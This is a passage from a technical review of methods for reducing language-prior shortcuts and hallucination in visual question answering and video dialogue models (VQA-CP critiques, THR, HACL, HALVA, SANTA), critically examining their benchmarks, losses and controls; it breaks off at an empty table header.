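Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) made the main critique of these results in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. They point out that in VQA-CP the answer frequencies for each question type are roughly reversed between training and test. A method can therefore score well by favouring answers that were rare in training, and many methods do so by design or by accident.

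Two further practices make this hard to notice. VQA-CP has no validation set, so most researchers chose their settings on the test set, which favours settings that exploit the reversal. They also measured ordinary performance after retraining on VQA v2. That dataset pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers, so its answer frequencies are more even and inverting them changes little. Teney and colleagues instead held out 8,000 of VQA-CP's training examples and tested the same trained model on those and on the test set.

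They then built deliberately crude methods. One ignores the image and draws answers at random, favoring those that were rarer in training. Another always gives a trained model's second choice. A third, the random-image method, also shows the model each question with an unrelated image and penalizes it for giving the correct answer a high probability in that case. A weight λ sets the strength of this penalty.

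| Method | VQA-CP test, all | VQA-CP test, yes/no | Held-out training data | Retrained on VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UpDn | 38.8% | 43.0% | 64.7% | 59.9% |
| Inverted random guessing | 31.8% | 83.3% | 24.4% | 27.5% |
| Second choice | 40.6% | 82.4% | 30.9% | 31.8% |
| Random images, λ = 5 | 51.2% | 75.1% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| Random images, λ = 12 | 55.4% | 83.9% | 54.2% | 57.2% |

Guessing without the image beat every method published at the time on yes-or-no questions. The random-image method with λ = 12 scores higher overall than any method in Niu and colleagues' comparison above, but it drops more than ten points on held-out data with the original frequencies. After retraining on VQA v2, the drop appears to be less than three points.

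Teney and colleagues leave open that some such penalties help. With λ = 5, accuracy on "other" questions rose from 44.0% to 46.0% on the test set and fell from 55.7% to 53.4% on held-out data. They read this as a sign of some real improvement. They recommend judging methods on "other" questions alone and always testing the same trained model on both sets.

### Gains from meaningless visual cues

The second critique concerns related methods that use human annotations to train a model to rely on the relevant parts of an image. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) retrained two of them, HINT and SCR, with irrelevant or random regions marked instead of the relevant ones. UpDn alone scored 40.1% on VQA-CP. HINT raised this to 48.2% with relevant regions, 48.0% with irrelevant regions and 48.1% with random ones. The figures for SCR,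 in the same order, were 49.1%, 49.2% and 49.1%. The differences between the three kinds of annotation were not statistically significant.

Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods work by making the model fit its training data less well, so that it relies less on how often each answer appears there. To test this, they added a loss that pushes the scores of all answers towards zero, whether the model is right or wrong. Applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, this loss gave an accuracy of 48.9% on VQA-CP, while accuracy fell from 84.0% to 78.0% on the training set and from 64.4% to 62.6% on VQA v2.

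This experiment didn't include RUBi or Learned-Mixin, so it doesn't show that a text-only branch is as unnecessary as the human annotations. But a penalty that uses no information about text shortcuts or images did better than RUBi on UpDn and about as well as Learned-Mixin, so a nine-point gain on VQA-CP isn't evidence that a model is using the image more.

Niu and colleagues answered part of the criticism by reporting results on held-out training data. One version of their method scored 49.7% on the VQA-CP test set and 65.5% on held-out data, about the same as Teney and colleagues' ordinary UpDn, so it evidently doesn't just invert the training frequencies. However, the version with the highest test score, 55.1%, scored only 57.9% on held-out data. The first version's gain again comes mainly from yes-or-no questions, and its accuracy on "other" questions is slightly below the uncorrected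 model's. One would expect this pattern if the method weakened the prior without improving the use of visual evidence.

### Counterfactual subtraction for video dialogue

*CE-VDG* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to video-grounded dialogue. Its motivating example is counting questions in AVSD. The answer to these is "one" 75.5% of the time, so a model may say that a man sneezes once when he sneezes four times.

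Subtracting probabilities works badly for generated sentences, because language models often write a word in pieces. After the piece "he", the continuation "llo" may be nearly certain with or without the video. Suppose the full model gives "llo" a probability of 0.98 and an unrelated piece 0.015, while the text-only model gives them 0.97 and 0.001. Subtraction leaves 0.010 for "llo" and 0.014 for the unrelated piece, so the model writes nonsense. The same happens with words that grammar makes predictable.

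Liu and colleagues therefore moved the subtraction from the answer to the training loss and applied it to entropies:

loss = cross-entropy + 0.01 × [H(answer | M, q) − H(answer | q)]

Here H is entropy and M stands for the video, the audio and the dialogue history together. The first entropy comes from the main model, and the second from a model that receives only the question. The bracketed expression is meant to estimate the negative of the mutual information between the answer and M, given the question.

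On the DSTC10 version of AVSD, the added term raised BLEU-4, which counts matching sequences of up to four words, from 0.384 to 0.397, and CIDEr from 0.987 to 1.008. Liu and colleagues report a much larger CIDEr gain for an older system, NLM, from 0.804 to 0.972. But 0.804 is NLM's published score, and their own implementation may differ from the original in more than the added term. On NExT-OE, a set of standalone questions about videos, a word-similarity score rose from 42.6 to 44.4 for counting questions and fell from 16.4 to 15.7 for questions about what happens next.

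None of these scores measures hallucination, and Liu and colleagues did not have people rate the answers. In their examples, the method corrects "one step" to "two steps" for a man who takes a couple of steps, but the model still describes a fan as on when it is off.

The formula makes the source of the gain doubtful, because it only subtracts one network's entropy from the other's. Unless the two networks share weights, the question-only model does not affect the main model's gradient, and the added term only rewards the main model for being confident. In Learned-Mixin, by contrast, the loss is computed on a probability that includes the text-only prediction, so that prediction changes the main model's gradient on every example.

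Liu and colleagues' own comparisons fit this reading. They replaced the question-only model with models that receive other inputs. CIDEr was 1.008 with the question-only model, 1.015 with a model given the question, video and audio, and 1.004 with one given everything except the question. If the benefit came from penalizing reliance on the question, the model without the question should have helped much less than the question-only model.

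Even a version of the penalty that worked as intended would not force a dialogue model to use the video. M includes the dialogue history, so the model could keep the penalty low by copying from earlier answers.

### The text-only model as a data filter

Most recent work on video no longer uses the text-only model in the loss. Zhang and colleagues use it to choose training data, and cite RUBi as one of the precursors to their approach. They kept only the 69% of training questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong without the videos or images, which amounts to reweighting each question by zero or one. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these questions with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

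| Training data | 16 frames | 32 frames | 64 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.6% | 56.1% | 57.2% |
| All questions | 52.0% | 53.9% | 53.3% |
| Questions GPT-5-mini got wrong | 56.8% | 58.5% | 59.5% |

The figures are average accuracy on VideoMME, VideoMMMU and MMVU. The model trained on the filtered data keeps gaining accuracy as it receives more frames, which is some evidence that it uses them. It also scores 3.5 to 5.0 points higher than the model trained on all the data on questions that GPT-5-mini can't answer from text.

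The choice of questions may not be the only difference in this comparison, because the scores for training on all questions come from Video-R1, an earlier model whose training included a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. Shrestha and colleagues' experiment suggests training on a random 69% of the questions as a control, to see how much of the gain remains. Another limitation is that the main results measure accuracy on multiple-choice questions, not hallucination in free-form answers.

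Subtraction is also still used, mostly to change word probabilities while a model generates its answer. The adversary is harder to apply to current models. Ramakrishnan and colleagues could remove information from a separate question vector, but a current vision-language model processes words and visual vectors together in the same layers. In dialogue, the model also needs the text to work out who "she" is and which box she threw.

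## The mutual-information penalty for video dialogue

Yoon and colleagues designed Text Hallucination Regularization (THR), a penalty for video-grounded dialogue. THR works on the model's internal features, so it doesn't need a separate question vector. At each word of the answer, it compares these features with those of a second model that never receives the question. Without the question, the second model can't determine the answer, so it does best by repeating phrases from the conversation that often appear in answers. If the main model's features depend on the second model's, Yoon and colleagues take this as a sign that the main model is copying too, and the penalty raises its loss.

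### Measuring text copying

The paper's evidence that copying causes errors comes from two earlier systems. On the AVSD validation set, the systems' answers had higher BLEU scores against the caption, the dialogue history and the question than the human reference answers did, and the difference was clearer among wrong answers.

An answer counted as "wrong" if its BLEU score against the reference was below 0.1. A BLEU score doesn't show whether a short answer is true. Which answers fall below the threshold also depends on the version of BLEU, which the paper doesn't specify. Without smoothing, BLEU-4 is zero if no four-word sequence matches, whereas BLEU-1 counts only single words.

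The table applies both versions to answers to two of the paper's questions. The reference answers are "he has a pair of glasses on during the video" and "they are both wearing regular clothes". The answer "yes he does" is invented.

| Answer | Right? | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "he does not wear glasses" | No | 0.15 | 0 |
| "yes he does" | Yes | 0.03 | 0 |
| "they both have black hair" | No | 0.33 | 0 |
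| "they are wearing regular shirts" | Yes | 0.65 | 0 |

With BLEU-1, the threshold counts both wrong answers as correct and a right one as wrong. With BLEU-4, it counts all four as wrong, including the answer about shirts, which Yoon and colleagues present as a success of their method.

Selecting answers by their overlap with the reference can also create the reported pattern. Suppose a model always repeats the question's wording ("yes she closes the box"), people do so half the time, and every answer is true. The model's answer counts as correct when the human answer also repeats the question, because the two overlap, and as wrong when the human answer is something like "yep, near the end". In the "wrong" group, every model answer repeats the question and no human answer does, even though the model has made no errors.

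Overlap with the input isn't necessarily a fault either. In one of the paper's examples, a man described in the history grabs a towel and some clothes "and then goes off screen". The questioner asks whether he places them anywhere, and the system answers "yes, he grabs a towel and clothes". The human answers that he doesn't, as far as one can see, "because he goes off screen with them". Both answers reuse the same earlier sentence, but the human answer uses the part relevant to the question.

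It would be better to have people judge which answers are wrong, then compare copying in the model's wrong and right answers. Yoon and colleagues also don't report whether copying falls after training with the penalty, which they could check by repeating the original measurement.

### The three models

THR needs three models, which Yoon and colleagues first train separately with ordinary cross-entropy. The main model receives the video, the dialogue history, the question and the part of the answer written so far. The no-question model receives the same inputs except the question, and the answer-only model receives just the partial answer.

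In the paper's illustration, the caption describes a person who sits on a sofa, opens a laptop and eats a bag of chips. The question is "what is the guy doing?", and the answer so far is "he opens a". The answer-only model can predict that the next word is probably a noun. The no-question model can also use the word "laptop" from the caption.

At the position of the last word written, each model's encoder produces a vector of 768 numbers. Call these vectors F for the main model, N for the no-question model and A for the answer-only model. The penalty doesn't compare F with N directly, because both have to represent grammar. After "he opens a", any competent model will represent the need for a noun, and penalizing that similarity would work against the cross-entropy loss. Yoon and colleagues therefore subtract the answer-only features:

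G = N − A

They then penalize dependence between F and G. With the subtraction, the penalty and the cross-entropy loss both fell and levelled off, but without it, minimizing the penalty kept the cross-entropy loss from converging properly.

This comparison shows that the subtraction helps training, but not that G contains only a tendency to copy. Suppose one feature of the no-question model is the sum of a grammar signal and a copying signal. If the answer-only model represents grammar the same way, subtracting its feature leaves the copying signal. But the two models train separately, so the answer-only model could represent grammar with the opposite sign. Subtraction would then double the grammar signal. Starting both models from the same pretrained weights would make this mismatch less likely.

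Yoon and colleagues offer a plot as evidence that the subtraction removes the grammar. It shows one of the 768 features for 512 validation examples. That feature is correlated between F and N but not between F and G. The other 767 could behave differently, and even uncorrelated features can depend on each other.

### Mutual information and its estimate

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

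I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, and H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is zero if X and Y are independent. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For two jointly Gaussian (bell-curve) variables with correlation ρ,

I = −½ log(1 − ρ²)

Lowering the correlation from 0.8 to 0.2 reduces the mutual information from 0.51 to 0.02 nats, a drop of 96%.

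There is no such formula for the features of a neural network, so Yoon and colleagues train another network to estimate the information. This estimator, T, gives a score to each pair of feature vectors. A matched pair takes F and G from the same example, and a mismatched pair takes them from different ones. The Donsker–Varadhan bound holds for any scoring function T:

I(F; G) ≥ average of T over matched pairs − log(average of e^T over mismatched pairs)

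The two sides are equal if T is the logarithm of the ratio of a pair's probability among matched pairs to its probability among mismatched pairs, plus any constant. Any other T makes the right-hand side lower than the true mutual information, so training the estimator to raise that side brings the estimate closer to the true value.

In the Gaussian example with a correlation of 0.8, suppose T can only be a multiple of the product xy. The best multiple is about 0.55, which gives a bound of 0.26 nats, half the true value. If T can also include multiples of x² and y², the bound reaches the true value of 0.51 nats.

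The main model and the estimator then train against each other:

min over the main model, max over the estimator: cross-entropy + 0.01 × estimated I(F; G)

In each epoch (a pass through the training data), the method alternates between updating the estimator to raise the estimate and updating the main model to lower the total. The other two models stay fixed, but they still affect what the main model learns because the estimator's score for a pair depends on both F and G. In CE-VDG, where Liu and colleagues subtract entropies, the question-only model apparently does not affect the main model this way.

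### Gains on AVSD

Yoon and colleagues tested the penalty on five systems. The T5 system is their own and uses the pretrained language model T5. The GPT-2 system is the winning DSTC8 entry by Li and colleagues, and the other three date from 2019 to 2021. Each cell gives the figure without the penalty, then the figure with it.

| System | BLEU-4, DSTC7 | CIDEr, DSTC7 | BLEU-4, DSTC8 | CIDEr, DSTC8 |
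|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge baseline | 0.305, 0.313 | 0.733, 0.762 | not reported | not reported |
| MTN | 0.128, 0.136 | 1.249, 1.265 | 0.402, 0.409 | 1.043, 1.079 |
| SCGA | 0.428, 0.430 | 1.193, 1.214 | 0.412, 0.425 | 1.113, 1.169 |
| GPT-2 | 0.459, 0.465 | 1.308, 1.331 | 0.445, 0.452 | 1.240, 1.287 |
| T5 | 0.461, 0.468 | 1.311, 1.335 | 0.445, 0.455 | 1.263, 1.304 |

(MTN's DSTC7 scores use one reference answer per question instead of six, so they aren't comparable with the others in those columns.)

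The best thing about these results is their consistency. Across nine comparisons with seven scores each, all 63 scores are higher with the penalty. The scores aren't independent, because they overlap heavily and the systems answer the same questions, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

Other differences in training are a more plausible explanation for the gains. THR adds a second stage of training, and Yoon and colleagues don't report a model that went through this stage without the penalty. For the GPT-2 system and the challenge baseline, the scores without the penalty match the published ones to three decimals, so they may come from someone else's training run. The T5 comparison avoids this problem. Its scores with the penalty are averages over five random seeds, but the spread isn't reported, so a reader can't tell how much of the 0.024 gain in CIDEr is noise.

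Zhang et al. (2023), in *Uncovering Hidden Connections*, report results that help judge the size of that gain. They built a different GPT-2 system for the same data and changed one thing at a time. When they switched from always choosing the most probable next word to beam search, which tracks several candidate sentences at once, CIDEr on DSTC7 rose from 1.254 to 1.344, an increase almost four times THR's. Removing the video lowered it from 1.344 to 1.316, about as much as THR raises it. THR's gain of 0.024 is therefore small compared with the effect of a routine setting, but even a system that used the video much better might not gain much more on this benchmark.

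### Which inputs the penalty should discourage

In the paper's formula, the no-question model receives the video as well as the dialogue history. Penalizing dependence between the two models' features would therefore also discourage the main model from using the video. Yoon and colleagues compared five choices of input on the DSTC7 validation set, with one reference answer per question. Each model also received the partial answer.

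| Input to the penalty's second model | BLEU-1 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| History | 0.324 | 1.513 |
| Video and history | 0.309 | 1.482 |
| Question | 0.289 | 1.329 |
| History and question | 0.279 | 1.306 |
| Video | 0.275 | 1.215 |

The best version, which they used for their main results, receives neither the video nor the question. The worst receives only the video, as expected if the penalty discourages use of whatever its second model receives. The versions' CIDEr scores span a range of 0.30, which also makes it unlikely that the penalty works just by disturbing training, as the annotation-based methods that Shrestha and colleagues tested seem to do.

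But if text shortcuts were the main problem, the history-and-question version should have done well. A model with that input estimates the language prior p(a | h, q), yet discouraging dependence on it gave the second-worst result. Yoon and colleagues say the question-only version did poorly because some AVSD answers follow from the question, so a model that ignores it loses useful information. That is reasonable, but it means the chosen penalty does not directly discourage guesses based on the question. Their glasses example is such a guess, because the history is about a sink, a faucet and a red bag, and the false answer could have copied its words about glasses only from the question.

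The table has no row for training without a penalty. The closest substitute is in *HEAR* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by some of the same researchers. It reports a CIDEr of 1.367 for an unpenalized T5 model on the same validation set, also with one reference. Three of the five versions score below that, so a penalty with the wrong second model may be worse than no penalty. However, the best version's lead of 0.146 is six times the gain on the test set, and much of that lead could come from differences in the two papers' training and generation settings.

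### Why full independence would be harmful

If the penalty reached zero, F would be independent of G, which comes from a model whose main input is the dialogue history. But a good answer must depend on the history, because the model needs the history to resolve the pronoun in a question such as "what colour is it?" The features have to differ between a conversation about a box and one about a shirt, even if the model takes the colour entirely from the video.

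Mutual information doesn't distinguish this use of the history from copying, because it measures how much the features depend on the history, not whether that dependence helps answer the question. Zhang et al. found that their system scored lower without the history than without the video (CIDEr of 1.301 versus 1.316), which suggests that a penalty strong enough to remove the dependence would make the answers worse.

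The low weight of 0.01 probably protects the model from this. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, lowering the correlation from 0.8 to 0.2 would reduce the total loss by only 0.005, about as much as raising the probability of a single recorded word from 50% to 50.25%. The real incentive may be larger, because vectors of 768 features can share far more information than two Gaussian variables. Yoon and colleagues didn't search for the best weight or report results at higher ones. Results at higher weights would show whether THR breaks down under a strong penalty, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues' adversary did.

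A model could also lower its penalty by answering from the question alone, which would make it depend less on the history but no more on the video.

### A lower bound can fall by itself

The penalty may not even reduce dependence as intended, because the estimator gives a lower bound on mutual information, which can be high even when the estimate is low. To guarantee low dependence, the main model would have to minimize an upper bound. The conference version of the paper prints the inequality backwards, as if the estimate were an upper bound, but the proof in its appendix gives the correct direction.

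The two-player training makes this a practical problem. The main model can reduce the penalty by becoming less dependent on G or by depending on it in a way the estimator misses. For example, suppose y always has the same size as x but a random sign. An estimator limited to multiples of xy gives zero, although y reveals the exact size of x. The estimator here is a neural network, which is much more flexible, but it has to find dependence among 1,536 numbers in batches of eight examples. The exponential in the bound makes this harder because a few rare pairs with high scores can dominate the average.

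Yoon and colleagues plot the estimate falling during training, which shows that the main model learned to lower the output of this particular estimator. A stricter check would be to freeze the trained main model and train a new, larger estimator on its features. If the new estimate were also low, the penalty would probably have worked as intended.

The same check on an ordinary T5 model would show how much dependence there was to begin with. To test whether reducing that dependence affects grounding, one could change the video, keep the text the same, and compare the two models' answers.

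### Questions about sound

Yoon and colleagues report one kind of failure. Asked "what kind of noise?", the penalized model answers "i can hear some noise", which is true but useless, and is copied from the dialogue history. They suspect the cause is the audio features, which have 128 dimensions, while the colour-image and motion features have 2,048 each. If they are right, the penalty can discourage copying without giving the model the audio information it needs for a better answer.

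The HEAR paper addressed this problem on the input side, by giving audio more weight when a question seems to be about sound and training the model to reconstruct missing stretches of audio from what surrounds them. Starting from the same T5 scores as THR, it reached a CIDEr of 1.376 on DSTC7 and 1.359 on DSTC8, compared with 1.335 and 1.304 for THR. Making better use of the audio therefore raised scores more than a penalty on text did, at least on metrics based on shared wording.

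The paper also reports a human evaluation of the THR model, in which eleven people rated answers to 50 questions about sound on a scale from 1 to 3.

| | GPT-2 system | T5 with THR | T5 with HEAR | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 1.81 | 2.15 | 2.41 | 2.86 |
| Grammar | 2.16 | 2.24 | 2.35 | 2.76 |
| Fluency | 2.41 | 2.58 | 2.62 | 2.81 |

On these questions, the THR model's answers are rated higher for meaning than the GPT-2 system's, with no loss of fluency. This is more relevant to hallucination than a gain in CIDEr. But the two systems use different language models, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the penalty. To do that, Yoon and colleagues would have needed ratings for the T5 model without the penalty, which has almost the same CIDEr as the GPT-2 system. An answer can also be rated low for meaning because it is vague or off the point, even if it isn't false.

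### Later work on the same task

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *M2K-VDG*, kept the idea of comparing models with different inputs, but used it to find the words that matter instead of penalizing features. They train one model with all the inputs and another with only the question. The weight of each word in the recorded answer is the absolute difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two models give it:

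w = |log p(word | question) − log p(word | video, audio, history, question)|

They divide each weight by the sentence's total, add 1, and multiply a new model's word scores by the results during training. If a recorded word has a final weight of 1.5 and a single rival, the weight raises the size of the gradient from 0.73 to 1.23 when the model scores the word one point below its rival, and lowers it from 0.12 to 0.07 when the word is two points ahead. Training thus concentrates on words that depend on inputs beyond the question and that the model still gets wrong. Those inputs include both the video and the history, so the method doesn't favour the video over the history. Unlike THR, it also has no term that discourages use of the history.

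On the DSTC10 version of AVSD, their model reached a CIDEr of 1.020, compared with 1.008 for the best earlier system in their table, which also used outside descriptions of the scene. THR isn't in that table. Liu and colleagues treat a low probability for the recorded word as a measure of hallucination, and take higher overlap scores as evidence that the model hallucinates less. But a model can give "clothes" a low probability because it prefers "shirts", which may be equally true.

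Zhang et al. cite the THR paper but list only its T5 model trained without the penalty. Their system has the highest CIDEr in their DSTC8 table, at 1.288, although THR had reached 1.304.

Their comparison with a larger vision-language model shows that such differences may be a weak indicator of whether answers are right. They fine-tuned Video-LLaVA-7B on AVSD and had ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) judge whether each answer matched the reference in meaning.

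| System | CIDEr, DSTC7 | Judged correct, DSTC7 | CIDEr, DSTC8 | Judged correct, DSTC8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang et al.'s system | 1.344 | 52.8% | 1.288 | 51.8% |
| Video-LLaVA-7B, fine-tuned | 1.199 | 50.3% | 1.142 | 52.3% |

On DSTC8, Video-LLaVA is 0.146 behind in CIDEr but slightly ahead in answers judged correct. THR's CIDEr gain on that dataset was only 0.041, so it could easily have come without any improvement in correctness. On DSTC7, Zhang et al.'s system slightly exceeds the THR model in both BLEU-4 and CIDEr, yet the judge rejected 47% of its answers. An old judge with one reference will reject some true answers, but a system can clearly score above 1.3 in CIDEr while giving many false answers.

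None of these later papers applies THR to a large vision-language model. Applying it to Video-LLaVA would require training two more models and estimating the dependence between vectors several times as long as T5's.

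## Contrastive losses with altered answers or altered videos

The THR penalty discourages a model from depending on the conversation, but it doesn't reward the model for using the video. A contrastive loss is meant to do that by raising the score of a matching video and answer above the scores of mismatched pairs. Researchers create the mismatched pairs by altering either the answer or the video. If they alter the answer, the model can learn to reject it from its wording alone.

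### A worked example

The score of a video and an answer can be the log-probability the model gives the answer, or the similarity between a vector for the video and a vector for the text. For a video with one true answer (score s⁺) and two false ones (s₁ and s₂), the loss is

loss = −log [e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ))]

This is cross-entropy for a choice among three listed answers. The temperature τ controls how much a difference in score affects the loss. Suppose τ = 1 and the question is where the woman in the bedroom tosses the box.

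| Answer | Score | Share | Size and direction of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| "towards the wall" (true) | 2 | 70.5% | up, 0.295 |
| "onto the bed" | 1 | 25.9% | down, 0.259 |
| "into the sea" | −1 | 3.5% | down, 0.035 |

The loss is −log 0.705, or 0.35. "Onto the bed" receives 88% of the downward push, while "into the sea" has almost no effect because the model already gives it a low score. A hard negative is a false answer that scores nearly as high as the true one, and much of the work on these losses is about how to produce good ones.

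### What the wording can give away

The score can be split into a part t(a) that depends only on the text and a part m(v, a) that depends on how well the video fits the answer:

s(v, a) = t(a) + m(v, a)

When the video stays the same and the answers differ, t(a) alone can make the loss small. Suppose a language model writes the false answers and tends to embellish them, so that the true answer is "towards the wall" and a false one is "gracefully towards the open window". A model that has learned to recognize this style, and gives every plain answer t = 5 and every embellished one t = 0, has a loss of only 0.013 against two false answers, even if m is always zero. False answers can also be easy to spot because they are implausible, such as a caption in which someone pours cooking oil into the sink.

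Keeping the answer and changing the video removes this shortcut. Suppose the oil goes into the wok in one clip and into the sink in another, and the model must choose which clip fits "into the wok". The text part is the same for both clips, so it cancels. A model that ignores the video therefore always has a loss of log 2, or 0.69, and training can lower that loss only through m.

This comparison doesn't guarantee correct answers, though. Consider these scores:

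| | "into the wok" | "into the sink" |
|---|---|---|
| Clip with oil going into the wok | 5 | 0 |
| Clip with oil going into the sink | 3 | 2 |

Each answer scores higher with its own clip, so the loss across videos is only 0.13. But the model still answers "into the wok" for the second clip because its language prior is too strong. A loss across answers penalizes this error and is 1.31 for the second clip.

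With both clips in the training data, a text-only model can't do well on the comparison across answers either. Each answer is true for one clip and false for the other, so the best the model can do is give the two answers equal probability, again with a loss of 0.69. The same holds for ordinary cross-entropy if the two answers are the only candidates. The altered video is therefore much of what prevents a model from doing well on text alone, whichever loss a researcher uses.

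The altered video also has to be similar to the original. If the original shows a kitchen and the altered video shows a football match, a model can match the answer "into the wok" to the correct video just by recognizing the kitchen.

A new method often introduces both a new loss and new data, which makes it hard to tell which one helped. *Hallucination Reduction in Video-Language Models via Hierarchical Multimodal Consistency* (Dang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), for example, combines a loss for telling meanings apart with larger and more diverse video datasets. The most informative control is a model trained on the same data with an ordinary loss.

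### HACL and HALVA on still images

*Hallucination Augmented Contrastive Learning for Multimodal Large Language Model* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced HACL, which adds a contrastive loss to the training stage that fits the connector between the visual encoder and the language model. HACL passes an image and its caption through the language model separately and takes the vector at the last position of each. The loss pulls matching vectors together and pushes mismatched ones apart. It also uses a false version of the caption, written by GPT-4, as a hard negative. The table shows F1 on POPE, the test of yes-or-no questions about objects.

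| Training | LLaVA | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.5 | 86.2 |
| With contrastive loss | 69.2 | 86.3 |
| With contrastive loss and false captions | 78.3 | 87.3 |

The original LLaVA answered "yes" to more than 99% of the questions, so its F1 was almost identical to that of a model that always answers "yes". HACL reduced the share of "yes" answers to 48%. Much of the 12-point gain therefore comes from removing this bias. LLaVA-1.5, which didn't have the bias, gained only about one point.

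The middle row uses the same images and captions as the first, so it shows that the loss has a small effect without new data. Adding the false captions has a larger effect, but this could come partly from the new text, since no control uses them with a different loss. General ability didn't suffer, and LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on VQA v2 rose from 78.5% to 79.1%.

Jiang and colleagues also plot the caption vectors for 200 photographs. True and false captions overlap before training and form separate groups afterwards, and they present this separation as a success. But the model computes these vectors without the image, so the separation must come from the captions' wording. This suggests that the text alone is enough to identify false captions.

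HALVA, from Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment*, compares phrases instead of whole captions. If the true description has "white shirt" where the false one has "black dress", the loss for that phrase is

loss = −log [P(true phrase) / (P(true phrase) + P(false phrase))]

If the true phrase has a probability of 0.20 and the altered phrase 0.05, the true phrase's share is 80% and the loss is 0.22. The other words in the description add nothing to this loss. A second term penalizes changes from the original model's word probabilities on reference answers, so that the model doesn't lose its other abilities.

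Many of the false phrases name things that often appear alongside what is in the picture. The language prior favours such phrases, so the model is less able to reject them just for being implausible. It could instead learn never to mention objects that commonly appear together, such as a tie near a wedding cake. But the share of real objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned on AMBER, a still-image hallucination benchmark, rose from 51.0% to 53.0%, which is evidence against this. The share of its descriptions with a false object, measured by CHAIR, fell from 50.0% to 41.4%, and the descriptions became about 8% shorter. The 13B version's CHAIR score improved much less, from 47.2% to 45.4%. Accuracy on VQA v2 stayed the same for both.

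Sarkar and colleagues trained on 21,500 pairs of responses, and Gemini Vision Pro wrote the true response in each pair. They mainly compare their models with the original models and with models released for other methods, which were trained on different data. These comparisons can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the new responses.

### SANTA

SANTA extends this approach to video. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment*, published it in December 2025. They argue that false captions should reflect the errors a particular model tends to make, so they have the model write its own. Training has four steps:

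1. **List the true words.** GPT-4o extracts the objects and actions from the caption supplied with a video, and a dictionary adds their synonyms and broader terms.
2. **Write a false caption.** The model describes the video but may not use any word on the list, so it has to choose its most probable alternative each time.
3. **Compare whole captions.** A contrastive loss matches the video with its true caption against the false caption and against the other videos and captions in the batch.
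4. **Compare objects and actions.** A tracking system follows each named object through the video, and a second loss matches the visual features from that region with the object's name. For actions, a small network combines the features of the two objects involved and matches the result with the verb. Objects and actions from the false caption serve as hard negatives.

As an example of step 2, suppose the model is describing the bedroom clip and has written "the woman opens the". It gives "box" a probability of 0.70, "container" 0.10, "door" 0.12 and all other words 0.08. The list rules out "box" and its broader term "container". The probability of "door" rises to 0.12 of the remaining 0.20, or 60%, and the model writes it.

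A word missing from the list can still be true of the video. If the woman also opens a door but the caption doesn't mention it, training pushes the model away from a true statement. The captions average 318 words, so such omissions are less likely but still possible. The true and false captions also come from different writers, so a model may still be able to tell them apart by style.

The total loss is ordinary cross-entropy plus the contrastive terms, which are weighted 0.5 for whole captions and 0.25 for objects and actions. Cross-entropy keeps the model's captions fluent, which the contrastive terms alone don't require.

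Chang and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 42,715 videos from MiraData, a collection with detailed captions. They also trained the same model on the same videos with cross-entropy alone, with HACL and with HALVA. This is the best-controlled comparison among the contrastive video studies discussed here. The first four columns cover captions of a video's overall content, and the last two give accuracy on multiple-choice questions. VidHal tests for hallucination, and the VideoMME scores are without subtitles.

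| Training | Unmatched objects | Unmatched actions | Objects covered | Actions covered | VidHal | VideoMME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 76.5% | 52.1% | 33.0% | 83.7% | 63.6% |
| Cross-entropy | 72.0% | 67.6% | 49.7% | 23.3% | 51.0% | 45.9% |
| HALVA | 78.9% | 75.0% | 50.5% | 29.4% | 80.4% | not reported |
| HACL | 70.0% | 65.2% | 53.7% | 29.9% | 82.1% | 59.7% |
| SANTA | 69.6% | 64.5% | 57.2% | 32.6% | 86.1% | 60.6% |

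The first two columns, which the paper calls hallucination scores, count objects and actions in the model's caption that don't match a word in the reference caption. A correct synonym counts as an error, so the rates are far higher than the true rate of false statements. Training on MiraData captions can also lower these scores by teaching the model the reference captions' vocabulary.

Cross-entropy alone lowers unmatched objects by 7.4 points and unmatched actions by 8.9, compared with 9.8 and 12.0 for SANTA, so about three quarters of SANTA's improvement on these two scores comes from the data. The contrastive terms make a bigger difference to coverage. With cross-entropy alone, the model mentions far fewer of the actions in the reference caption, while SANTA keeps coverage of actions almost unchanged and raises coverage of objects.

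A second test uses captions from other datasets and scores them with CLIP, an image–text encoder. Precision rose from 36.4 for the original model to 38.2 with cross-entropy, 38.9 with HACL and 39.4 with SANTA. More than half of SANTA's gain again came from the training data, since cross-entropy alone added 1.8 of the 3.0 points.

The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret. Cross-entropy training cut VidHal accuracy by almost 33 points, while SANTA, which uses the same cross-entropy term and captions, raised it by 2.4 points. Better grounding is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The model trained with cross-entropy may have lost some of its ability to answer multiple-choice questions because its training data had none, and SANTA's contrastive terms may have limited how far the model changed. If so, comparing SANTA with the original model measures its effect on hallucination more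 fairly than comparing it with the cross-entropy control.

SANTA also lost 3.0 points on VideoMME, or 2.7 with subtitles. Chang and colleagues suspect the cause is training only on captions and suggest adding questions to the training data. On Dream1k, a test of video descriptions, SANTA scored 32.7, about the same as the original model's 32.5.

Their ablation adds one part at a time. The scores are F1, which combines matching and coverage, averaged over three kinds of caption.

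| Training loss | Objects | Actions |
|---|---|---|
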